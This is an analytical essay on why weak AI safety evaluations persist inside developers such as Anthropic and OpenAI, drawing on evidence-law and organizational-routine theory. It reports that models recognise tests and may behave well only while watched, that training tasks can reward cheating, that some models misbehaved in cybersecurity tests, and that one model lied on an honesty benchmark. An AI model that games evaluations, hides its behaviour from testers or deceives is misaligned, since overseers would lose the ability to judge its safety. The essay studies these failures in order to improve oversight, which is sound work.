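# Why ineffective safety evaluation routines persist inside AI developers

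## What safety evaluations do and when one is ineffective

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to find out whether they are dangerous. These safety evaluations test for harmful abilities, such as skill at planning a biological attack, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users. They range from automatically marked questions to exercises in which experts attack the model. Companies use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

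Some of these tests would give much the same result whether or not the model was dangerous, and some give a result that nobody would act on. Yet such a test can stay in use release after release and become an organizational routine, a repeated pattern of action that several people share and that survives changes of staff. Scholars of organizations and of industrial accidents have long studied why practices that achieve little survive. Some point to how organizations learn, and others to their need to look diligent. A simpler explanation is that the test costs little compared with what the release earns.

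### From training to release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published an account of how they assess a new model.

Question sets come early because they take little effort to run. Engineers give the model a fixed list of questions or tasks, software marks the answers, and the team can repeat the test on every new version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes "scalable evaluations" that measure proxies for a danger, with the score that would cause concern set in advance. A low score can help rule out the danger, but a high score does not prove that it exists.

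A dangerous-capability test concerns one specified harm. For example, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for most kinds of harm. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Researchers can investigate whether a model gives this help with a written test on laboratory problems or, more directly, with a trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't.

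In red teaming, specialists act as attackers who try to get forbidden help from the model or bypass its safeguards, and they report what worked. OpenAI uses red teaming, expert consultations and expensive evaluations by outside bodies to check what the question sets suggested.

Somebody then has to turn the evidence into a decision. At OpenAI, whether a model has reached a tier is a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior staff, recommends what to do next. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can back the release or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections. It cannot impose any of these. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework (a published policy that links evaluation results to safeguards or release decisions), the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation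 and a board committee oversees the outcome. The leadership also briefs that committee on the evaluations for major releases, as OpenAI promised in *Update on safety and security practices*.

The staff below this structure changed in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice president in July, as its head of safety left. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

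Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the work differently. In-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

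Risk Reports come out every three to six months, regardless of when models are released. When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's evaluations in a system card. OpenAI publishes system cards too. They inform customers, researchers and regulators, but the company has usually decided to release the model by the time outsiders read them.

### Two conditions and four failures

A safety evaluation is effective if its result would probably have been different had the model been dangerous, and if that result could have changed a decision. An evaluation that fails either condition is ineffective. The decision could be to block release, retrain the model, restrict access, add a safeguard or test further.

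The condition about danger concerns probative value, or how much a result should change a careful person's belief about whether the model is safe. American evidence law pairs the same two ideas. Until it was reworded in 2011, federal Rule 401 treated evidence as relevant if it made a fact more or less probable and that fact was "of consequence to the determination of the action", according to an EPFL reference page.

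Engineers of aircraft and nuclear systems use a version of this test. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask how much a piece of evidence adds to prior belief in a claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal fits the claim that the model is safe, but it also fits the claim that the model would explain everything if asked differently, so on its own it does little to decide between them.

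An evaluation can fail in four ways, each with its own remedy.

An evaluation can test for the right ability or behaviour and still pass a dangerous model, often because the testers did not draw out everything the model could do. Anthropic (2026) conceded in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the resulting risk to be low. Better technique can fix this problem. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to fix because the model may behave well only during the test. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A clean result is weaker evidence of safety the more closely a model fits that description.

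A test can also measure something other than what the developer needs to know. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the measured claim, which is what the testers observed, from the useful claim they want to draw from it. For example, "The model answered few of these virology questions correctly" is a measured claim, and "The model would not help a novice to make a weapon" is a useful one. Connecting them requires a theory of how written answers relate to success in a laboratory. If that theory is wrong, the developer needs a different test, because running the same questions more carefully does not help.

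Other tests become ineffective as models improve. A question set that once separated weak models from strong ones can reach saturation, the point where every new model scores near the top and a result no longer rules anything out. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds, for the ability to do AI research, was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Saturation is easy to overlook because the test used to work and nobody has changed it. A saturated test needs to be replaced with a harder one.

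Finally, even an accurate result may not affect any decision. It may arrive after the company has committed to a launch. The company may also have already chosen the cautious option, as OpenAI did when it treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. The safeguards then apply whatever another test of that threshold shows, though the test may help with planning for the next threshold. That case is harmless, but it is more troubling when nobody has said beforehand what result would stop a release.

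According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy tied capability levels to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Admitting this is reasonable when the available tests are poor, but the lack of detail makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a particular result could have changed what the company did.

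A test can be worth running even though it passes some dangerous models and flags some safe ones, as every useful test does. The value of red teaming depends on its purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby put it among the methods that "deliver very low confidence" when engineers cannot see how a system works inside. But a red team that finds a way round a safeguard gives its colleagues something to fix, and that alone may justify the effort. It is a mistake to treat a failure to find flaws as strong evidence that there are none.

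In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see this mistake in much current work on AI safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one step in the argument. In their reading, the AI work presents a model as safe because the developer could not find problems with it at release. Their criticism of relying on tests alone is fair, although some of the authors they discuss do mention earlier stages of development.

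### What a pass is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on a number that a developer seldom knows. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that a test wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and 855 of the safe ones pass. Let *d* be the share of dangerous models that the test flags. The chance that a model is dangerous, given that it has passed, is then

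0.10 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.10 × (1 − *d*) + 0.90 × 0.95].

If the test flags 30% of dangerous models, 70 of them pass along with the 855 safe ones, and the risk falls only from 10% to about 7.6%. If it flags 90%, only 10 get through and the risk falls to about 1.2%.

| Share of dangerous models flagged | Dangerous models among those that pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
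| 5% | 95 of 950 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 70 of 925 | 7.6% | 40% |
| 60% | 40 of 895 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 10 of 865 | 1.2% | 67% |

A test that flags 5% of dangerous models is worthless, because it flags the same share of safe ones. If a test flags 30% of dangerous models, a flag is serious and raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 40%. But more than 90% of that test's results are passes, and a pass is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

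Whether a middling test is good enough depends on the decision it informs. If a company will release a model only when the risk is below 5%, a pass on the 30% test is never enough to allow release, so the result should not change what the company does. A pass on the 60% test is enough, so that test is useful despite being imperfect. If the company tolerated a risk of 15%, even the 30% test would have some use, because a flag would stop a release that would otherwise go ahead, though a pass would still offer little reassurance.

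Developers run many tests, which helps less than one might expect because the tests can share blind spots. Five separate 30% tests would lower the risk to about 2.4% after five passes if their errors were independent. If all five shared the same blind spot, the later passes would add nothing to the first, and the risk would stay at 7.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn that engineers cannot simply assume that backup components in critical systems fail independently.

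A developer can tell little from the results alone about which kind of test it has, because ten clean passes in a row would be unremarkable with either. If it put ten models from this mix through the 30% test, it would see no flags about 46% of the time, compared with about 23% for the 90% test. To learn the detection rate, the developer has to try the test on models it knows to be dangerous, such as ones in which its own staff have planted a flaw.

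### Probative blindness

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) gives the name "probative blindness" to cases where a safety activity provides unwarranted assurance of safety, as when an organization takes comfort from a weak test. The two safety researchers find it both in accidents investigated with hindsight and in everyday safety work. They distinguish it from other phenomena and use historical cases to discuss its characteristics and causes, so that organizations can examine the probative value of their current safety activities.

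In the example above, a company would suffer from probative blindness if it ran the 30% test but felt as secure as the 90% test would justify. It would act as though the risk were 1.2% when it was 7.6%. The definition requires more confidence than the evidence supports, so it excludes bad luck. Even the 90% test passes 10 dangerous models in every 1,000 models tested, and a company that released one of them would have misjudged the model even though its trust in the test was justified. The definition also excludes an employee who knows that a test is uninformative but presents it to the board as sound, although the board may suffer from probative blindness. A test that everyone involved knows is useless also falls outside the definition, because it wastes effort but misleads nobody.

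Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance work. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which writing a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a conclusion already reached. Expert judgment may not correct these problems. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) concludes that expert estimates of risk do not have superior accuracy and that combining several of them does not make them more valid. This finding is directly relevant to frameworks that end in a holistic judgment.

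External reviews could reveal that an evaluation is ineffective, but some don't cover that question. The third-party review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year covers procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed every step without asking whether an evaluation could have detected anything. Another kind of external review does examine the reasoning in a Risk Report, but Anthropic's policy requires it only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version, or when the trust asks for it.

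Developers know about some limits of their evaluations, so ignorance cannot fully explain why ineffective ones persist. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Developers can also decide not to rely on a test. OpenAI, for example, thinks that monitoring after release may work better than evaluation before release for addressing the risk that a model manipulates public opinion. Why, then, do capable people keep running a test when they have good reason to think it provides little information?

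## Evidence of weak evaluations at AI developers

There is strong evidence that some safety evaluations are poor indicators of whether a model is safe. The evidence that developers knowingly keep such tests is weaker, and some developers have rebuilt or replaced a weak test within months.

### Whether tests measure what they claim

Many tests for language models come with little evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, from articles at leading machine learning and language technology conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine specialists read the articles to assess construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability or trait in question.

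Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often had this problem because they measured contested concepts such as "harmlessness".

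These figures cover published research, and developers also run private tests that may be better or worse. A test can be valid even if its author never showed that it was. The percentages are rough, because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the error would have to be very large for a practice reported at 16% to actually be common.

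Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but those tests don't show whether a beginner could use the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that tested this. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The researchers chose models that did well on biology benchmarks and ran them without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

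Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6%). But the AI group grew cells successfully more often (68.8% to 55.3%), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance, and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Participants had the most trouble getting useful help with molecular cloning, where the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

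A developer that relied on the written tests in this case would have overestimated how much its model helped beginners, and might have added safeguards too early. This error is less dangerous than missing a real threat, but it shows that the theory connecting written answers to laboratory success was wrong, at least for these models and users.

So few people in the trial finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, meaning the AI could have cut a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Repeating the trial for every release would be difficult, since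 it took eight weeks and Anthropic released two major models three weeks apart in September 2026.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is now common enough to cast doubt on many behavioural tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from ordinary use. The models read 413 transcripts of evaluations, including some that developers report in recent system cards, and 333 transcripts of real use. They then answered up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test.

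The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for its oldest model in the study to 0.89 for its newest.

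A model that can recognize a test may not notice one unprompted, or may notice and behave no differently. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the models' scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble the conversations people have with a particular company's model.

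Other findings suggest that recognising a test does affect a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-relevant behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

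A pass on the test that flags 90% of dangerous models lowers the risk that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.2%. If half of the dangerous models recognized the test and behaved well throughout, the test would flag only 45% of dangerous models, and the risk after a pass would be about 6%. The testers would see nothing unusual, because the models that fooled them would look exactly like safe ones.

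*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator judged its own tests to have become unreliable. The evaluator avoided an ineffective routine by withholding assurance once it had reason to doubt the tests.

### Tests that models outgrow

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has one of the best-documented cases of saturation. Its time-horizon test finds the length of software task that a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most tasks in the original version, published in March 2025, took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR (2026) introduced a rebuilt version in January 2026.

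Five weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the test as nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On that result, the model could manage less than a day's work or more than a week's.

METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's original results showed the length of task that leading models can complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, if a test's longest tasks are four times as long as the best model can manage,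 models will be able to complete them in about eight months. METR also included more open-ended work, which is harder to score. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Even before a test saturates, a score can be hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours required much more.

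Anthropic reported a similar problem with its own tests. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company said it hoped to develop new ways to assess AI research ability, "especially as current methods saturate". It still rated the risk from automated research as very low, because it judged Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to fully automate the work. That judgment may well have been right, but a saturated test could not have provided much of the evidence for it.

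Cybersecurity tests have also become outdated. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that many leading models score highly on routine hacking tests, so developers and outside testers struggle to tell how capable the models are. EquiStamp, which builds evaluations, received a request for a harder version of a popular test. To make it realistic, the company would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

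### What Anthropic kept and changed

Weak tests matter more if developers keep relying on them. Anthropic released three major models in about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, so readers can compare what it concluded each time. The September entries below come from the executive summaries of two Anthropic *System Cards* (2026), one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and one for Claude Opus 5.5. The November entries come from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the next card.

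| Risk | Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Opus 5.5, 22 September | Mythos 5.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with novel biological or chemical weapons | Below the threshold, with some uncertainty | Below the threshold, and only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 | Below the threshold |
| Automated AI research | Low risk, with acceleration in line with current trends | No sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | Below the threshold |
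| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Low, previously very low | Low | Low |

The ratings hardly changed. This could be because the tests were sound and the models similar, or because the tests always produce the same answer. The evidence behind each row gives a better idea of which it was.

In biology, Anthropic kept an exercise in which expert teams use the model to work on a difficult scientific problem and specialists grade their reports. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Keeping this test was reasonable because it can distinguish between successive models and scores are still far below the maximum.

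The problem is how the result feeds into a decision. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell below the threshold but wanted to know what score would have put it above. Scores may rise a little with each new model until a model is dangerous, and Mowshowitz was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

For AI research, Anthropic cited outside testing as "consistent with" its own assessment of Opus 5.5. METR (2026) did some of that testing before release, with five tasks and ten business days of access to the model. METR stated that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any particular threshold. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it. Anthropic's description was accurate, but five tasks on their own could hardly show whether AI had sped up a company's research by half or doubled its pace.

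Anthropic later gave METR extensive access to internal evidence for a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) interpreted the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic itself said that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

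The question turned out to be much closer than the short test before release could have revealed. The September assessment may still have been right, since METR's range includes figures well below two, only part of the speed-up came from AI, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

The rating changed only for misalignment, and a routine evaluation did not prompt the change. Anthropic raised the risk from very low to low after disclosing that its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published three weeks after the previous system card, reports that Anthropic then added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests. Opus 5.5 earned the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations.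 Anthropic still left the overall risk at low, so it evidently did not consider a record score enough to restore its earlier confidence.

Anthropic also published unwelcome results from some of the tests. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's comparison of AI agents. An organization that ran evaluations only for show would have little reason to publish that result.

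### Weaknesses that developers disclose

Anthropic also acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not think these errors posed a significant risk with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

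One example is Anthropic's check for training tasks that reward cheating, which it runs before using the tasks. The check had caught numerous faulty tasks, which staff then fixed, but it had also missed some. Anthropic had "not quantified the effectiveness" of the process, so it knew little about the check's detection rate. It also ran a separate search for tasks that might encourage a model to seek power and found nothing concerning. How reassuring that result is depends on how reliably the search detects such tasks.

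Three days after publishing the document, Anthropic corrected its description of another test. The original text could have led readers to think that red teamers had attacked the whole system for monitoring the model's training, when they had attacked only one key component. The correction is to the company's credit, but it also shows how easily a summary can make a narrow test sound like broad assurance.

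By August 2026, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Revising a threshold can be a sensible response to a saturated test, but it makes successive reports harder to compare, because a model may be below the threshold in both even though the threshold has changed. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

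### OpenAI, xAI and Google

Outside assessments give some idea of how other developers use their tests. The Midas Project tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and identifies violations by comparing what a company did with what its framework promised. It publishes individual cases but does not score the quality of the evaluations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the project, describes several of these cases.

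OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that the company had intended the safeguards to apply only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability, so even under its own interpretation, it could not reliably tell whether the safeguards applied.

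At xAI, a test detected dishonesty in a model but did not stop its release. The company had set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a public honesty benchmark. A week after publishing the rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

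In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing safety evaluations still applied because the underlying model had not changed. Google later said that it had also run further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. If so, Google may have failed to disclose its testing rather than failed to test.

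The Midas Project's cases show that the link between tests and decisions is also weak at some developers besides Anthropic. Because the project looks for broken promises, its cases cannot show how often companies keep them.

### How common persistence is

Nobody has published figures on how many ineffective evaluations exist across developers, or how long they last. The detailed evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and may not apply to companies that disclose less. In that evidence, developers usually acknowledge a weakness, adjust the test and keep using it. Cases where a developer knowingly keeps a useless test unchanged are much harder to find.

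Ineffective evaluations are hard to identify partly because public documents leave out the necessary information. A system card reports what a test found, but rarely what result would have delayed the release. It does not reveal whether staff objected to a test or whether managers had already chosen a launch date. If a developer quietly drops an evaluation, readers may be unable to tell whether it did so because the evaluation was obsolete or because it was inconvenient.

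Outside evaluators see more, but they cannot always share it. METR wrote of its October assessment that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Evaluators' access also depends on the companies' goodwill. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side".

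System cards also describe a model at a single moment. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test, now repeated after models are released, that uses 542 biology prompts written by specialists to measure how often a model refuses hazardous requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Most models from ten developers changed little between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. An evaluation reported in a system card can therefore be accurate on the day of release and out of date a few weeks later.

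## How a test becomes an organizational routine

An ineffective test can persist without anyone deciding to keep it. The organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March offered an explanation in 1963, when they argued that people in companies mostly follow standard operating procedures instead of working out the best action each time. Staff use a procedure more often after it has helped them meet a target, and less often after a failure. Cyert and March accepted that procedures change, but thought many changed slowly enough that a researcher could model a company by assuming its rules changed only modestly.

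The economists Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, compared routines to individual skills. A good typist types "the" without choosing each letter and could not fully explain how. A routine is similar but involves many people. Each worker has to know one job and recognize the signals that call for it, such as a half-built car arriving on the line. Nobody has to understand the whole procedure. Files and manuals help, but organizations mostly "remember by doing", so a procedure deteriorates unless people keep using it.

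Routines let a large organization do more than any one engineer could plan. But people using a well-practised skill don't deliberately choose each action, so they may carry on as before when circumstances have changed. Nelson and Winter give the example of an American driver in England who steers to the right to avoid oncoming traffic.

March and Barbara Levitt later described in *Organizational Learning* (1988) how organizations turn experience into routines. These routines survive staff turnover because newcomers learn them from rule books, training and colleagues. However, newcomers receive "the lessons, but not the history". They may know that a procedure is the right one without knowing what problem it solved, so they cannot easily tell when the problem has gone away.

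### Routines as a truce

Nelson and Winter argued that people in an organization go along with a routine, despite wanting different things, because it is a kind of truce. Managers and staff settle on the usual amount of work, with the usual complaints, and nobody demands major changes. The truce can even include lateness and rule-breaking, provided everyone expects them. Its terms are seldom explicit, and breaking them could restart the conflict. An employee may drop a proposal that would benefit the company because colleagues would take it as a provocation.

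AI developers have similar divisions. Safety staff want time to investigate a model and the power to delay it, while product staff want a launch date they can rely on. A fixed set of tests partly satisfies both groups, because safety staff know that every model will go through the tests and product staff know how long this will take. If someone points out that one of the tests has become uninformative, the two groups may have to renegotiate how many weeks testing gets and what result would stop a launch. Safety staff might have more to lose, because they could give up the old test and never get a replacement, so they may defend a test they privately consider weak.

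A truce can also hide changes in what people do. In 2003 Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished a routine's ostensive aspect, the general idea people have of it, from its performative aspect, what particular people do on a particular occasion. "We test every model for help with biological weapons" describes a routine in general, but each performance depends on which version of the model the team tested, how many attempts it allowed and whether anyone read the answers. Colleagues who know only the description will tend to assume that the performance matches it. Anthropic's April 2026 correction about its red-teaming exercise dealt with such a mismatch. Sociologists call a lasting gap between policy and practice "decoupling".

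### Experiments with a card game

Routines are hard to observe inside companies, so Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan created one in a laboratory for *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994). In their experiment, two players work together to get the two of hearts onto a target. The game uses six cards: the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card. Of the other four, one lies face up on the target, another face up beside it, and two face down.

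On each turn, a player swaps cards with the board or passes. One player can swap with the target only if the two cards have the same suit, and the other only if they have the same number. The players cannot talk or see each other's cards. They earn more by using fewer moves and finishing more hands in the time allowed.

Pairs of players developed interlocking sequences of moves that had the main characteristics of organizational routines. Cohen and Bacdayan argued that the players stored their parts in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is fairly automatic and hard to put into words. They warned that people can carry such sequences over to situations where the sequences don't fit.

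In *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, Egidi (1995) repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who each played 40 hands. Because there were too many possible sequences to memorize, players learned a few personal rules about what to do when they saw a certain card or move. The joint routine emerged from the two sets of rules without either player planning it.

Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo then tested whether early experience determines which routine a pair adopts. *Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior* (Bonini and Egidi, 1999) describes the results. Suppose the four of clubs is on the target. The player who matches numbers can replace it with the four of hearts, and the partner can then finish with the two of hearts. Alternatively, the player who matches suits can play the two of clubs, and the other player can then finish with the two of hearts.

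The experimenters gave 30 pairs 15 practice hands that favoured the first strategy, and another 30 pairs 15 hands that favoured the second. All 60 pairs then played the same 27 hands, on which the strategies were equally efficient overall. Each group still used its practised strategy more often than the other group did. Ten pairs used a single strategy throughout.

Those ten pairs also did better overall than the flexible ones. When a player always follows one strategy, the partner knows what each move means, but a flexible player's moves can be ambiguous. Routines therefore have benefits, and an organization would lose some of them if it reconsidered every test before every release.

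In a follow-up experiment by Bonini and Egidi, players received similar training and then a few hands in which their usual strategy led to a dead end. In one, the four of hearts was on the target and the player who matched numbers already held the two of hearts. That player only had to make the card available to the partner, who could have placed it on the target. But of the 23 pairs who had learned the strategy that starts with the two of clubs, nine began their usual sequence anyway and got stuck, and could finish only by undoing earlier moves. In a hand designed to trap users of the other strategy, 10 of 21 pairs got stuck.

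In another hand of the card game, one player held a card that the partner needed. Only two of 21 pairs used a cooperative sequence, in which the player passes the card on. In 17 pairs, both players began by searching for the card they each wanted, so the player holding the partner's card put it face down on the board. They did their own jobs in the usual way even though this made the shared task harder.

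These experiments show that people can quickly form a routine and then misapply it, but not that they usually do. More than half of the trained pairs avoided each trap. Colleagues in a company can also talk, so an employee can ask what a test is for. But mistakes were easier to notice in the game than they would be in a company, because players who chose the wrong strategy got stuck, while an uninformative safety test still runs to the end and produces a normal-looking score.

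### From one researcher's test to a permanent one

The same thing could happen to a safety evaluation. In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI developer writes 200 questions about growing viruses to help assess a single new model. Specialists answer 60% of them correctly, so the team agrees to treat any lower score as reassuring. The researcher knows that this threshold is a guess and that some of the questions are poor. The test still provides some evidence, because a model that knew a lot about viruses would probably score higher than one that didn't.

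An engineer then adds the questions to the automated test suite, which runs on every new version of every model. This saves work, but it also means nobody needs to read the answers any more. Levitt and March noticed a similar trade-off when companies began to computerize their procedures. Computers made routines cheaper to record and more reliable to repeat, but removed some of the "casual validity checking" that people do along the way. The researcher used to notice when a model refused a question it could have answered, whereas the software just marks the refusal as a wrong answer.

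When the company releases the model, it lists the model's score in the system card. People outside the safety team start to use the score, and one employee becomes responsible for producing it. Levitt and March observed that organizational structures create advocates for routines in this way. The company would now have to explain leaving the score out of a later system card, because readers might suspect it of hiding a bad result.

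The researcher then leaves. The successor learns that a score below 60% means low risk, but not that the threshold was a guess or that someone should check for refusals. By then, the developer has trained its models to refuse most questions about dangerous viruses. The newest model scores 20%, and it would score about 20% whether or not it could help an attacker who bypassed the refusals. The test has become ineffective, but the falling score looks like evidence that the risk has fallen.

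Later teams also have reason to keep the test because they want to compare new models with old ones, and changing the questions or the marking would make the scores no longer comparable. Each release adds a score to the series and makes it seem more valuable, even if the scores no longer measure what the researcher intended. Staff have also become good at running the old test, which can make an untried replacement look worse than it is.

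Every decision in this example is reasonable, and nobody chooses to keep an ineffective test. The outcome is still avoidable, because the successor could discover the refusals by reading a few dozen answers. The process should therefore be most common where a test is automated and inexpensive to run, its author has left and the company reports its score. It should be less common in exercises that specialists grade by hand, such as Anthropic's biology trial. Researchers could check this prediction if they knew who wrote each test, why, and when someone last examined the answers, but developers seldom publish that information.

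### Interviews with red teamers in China

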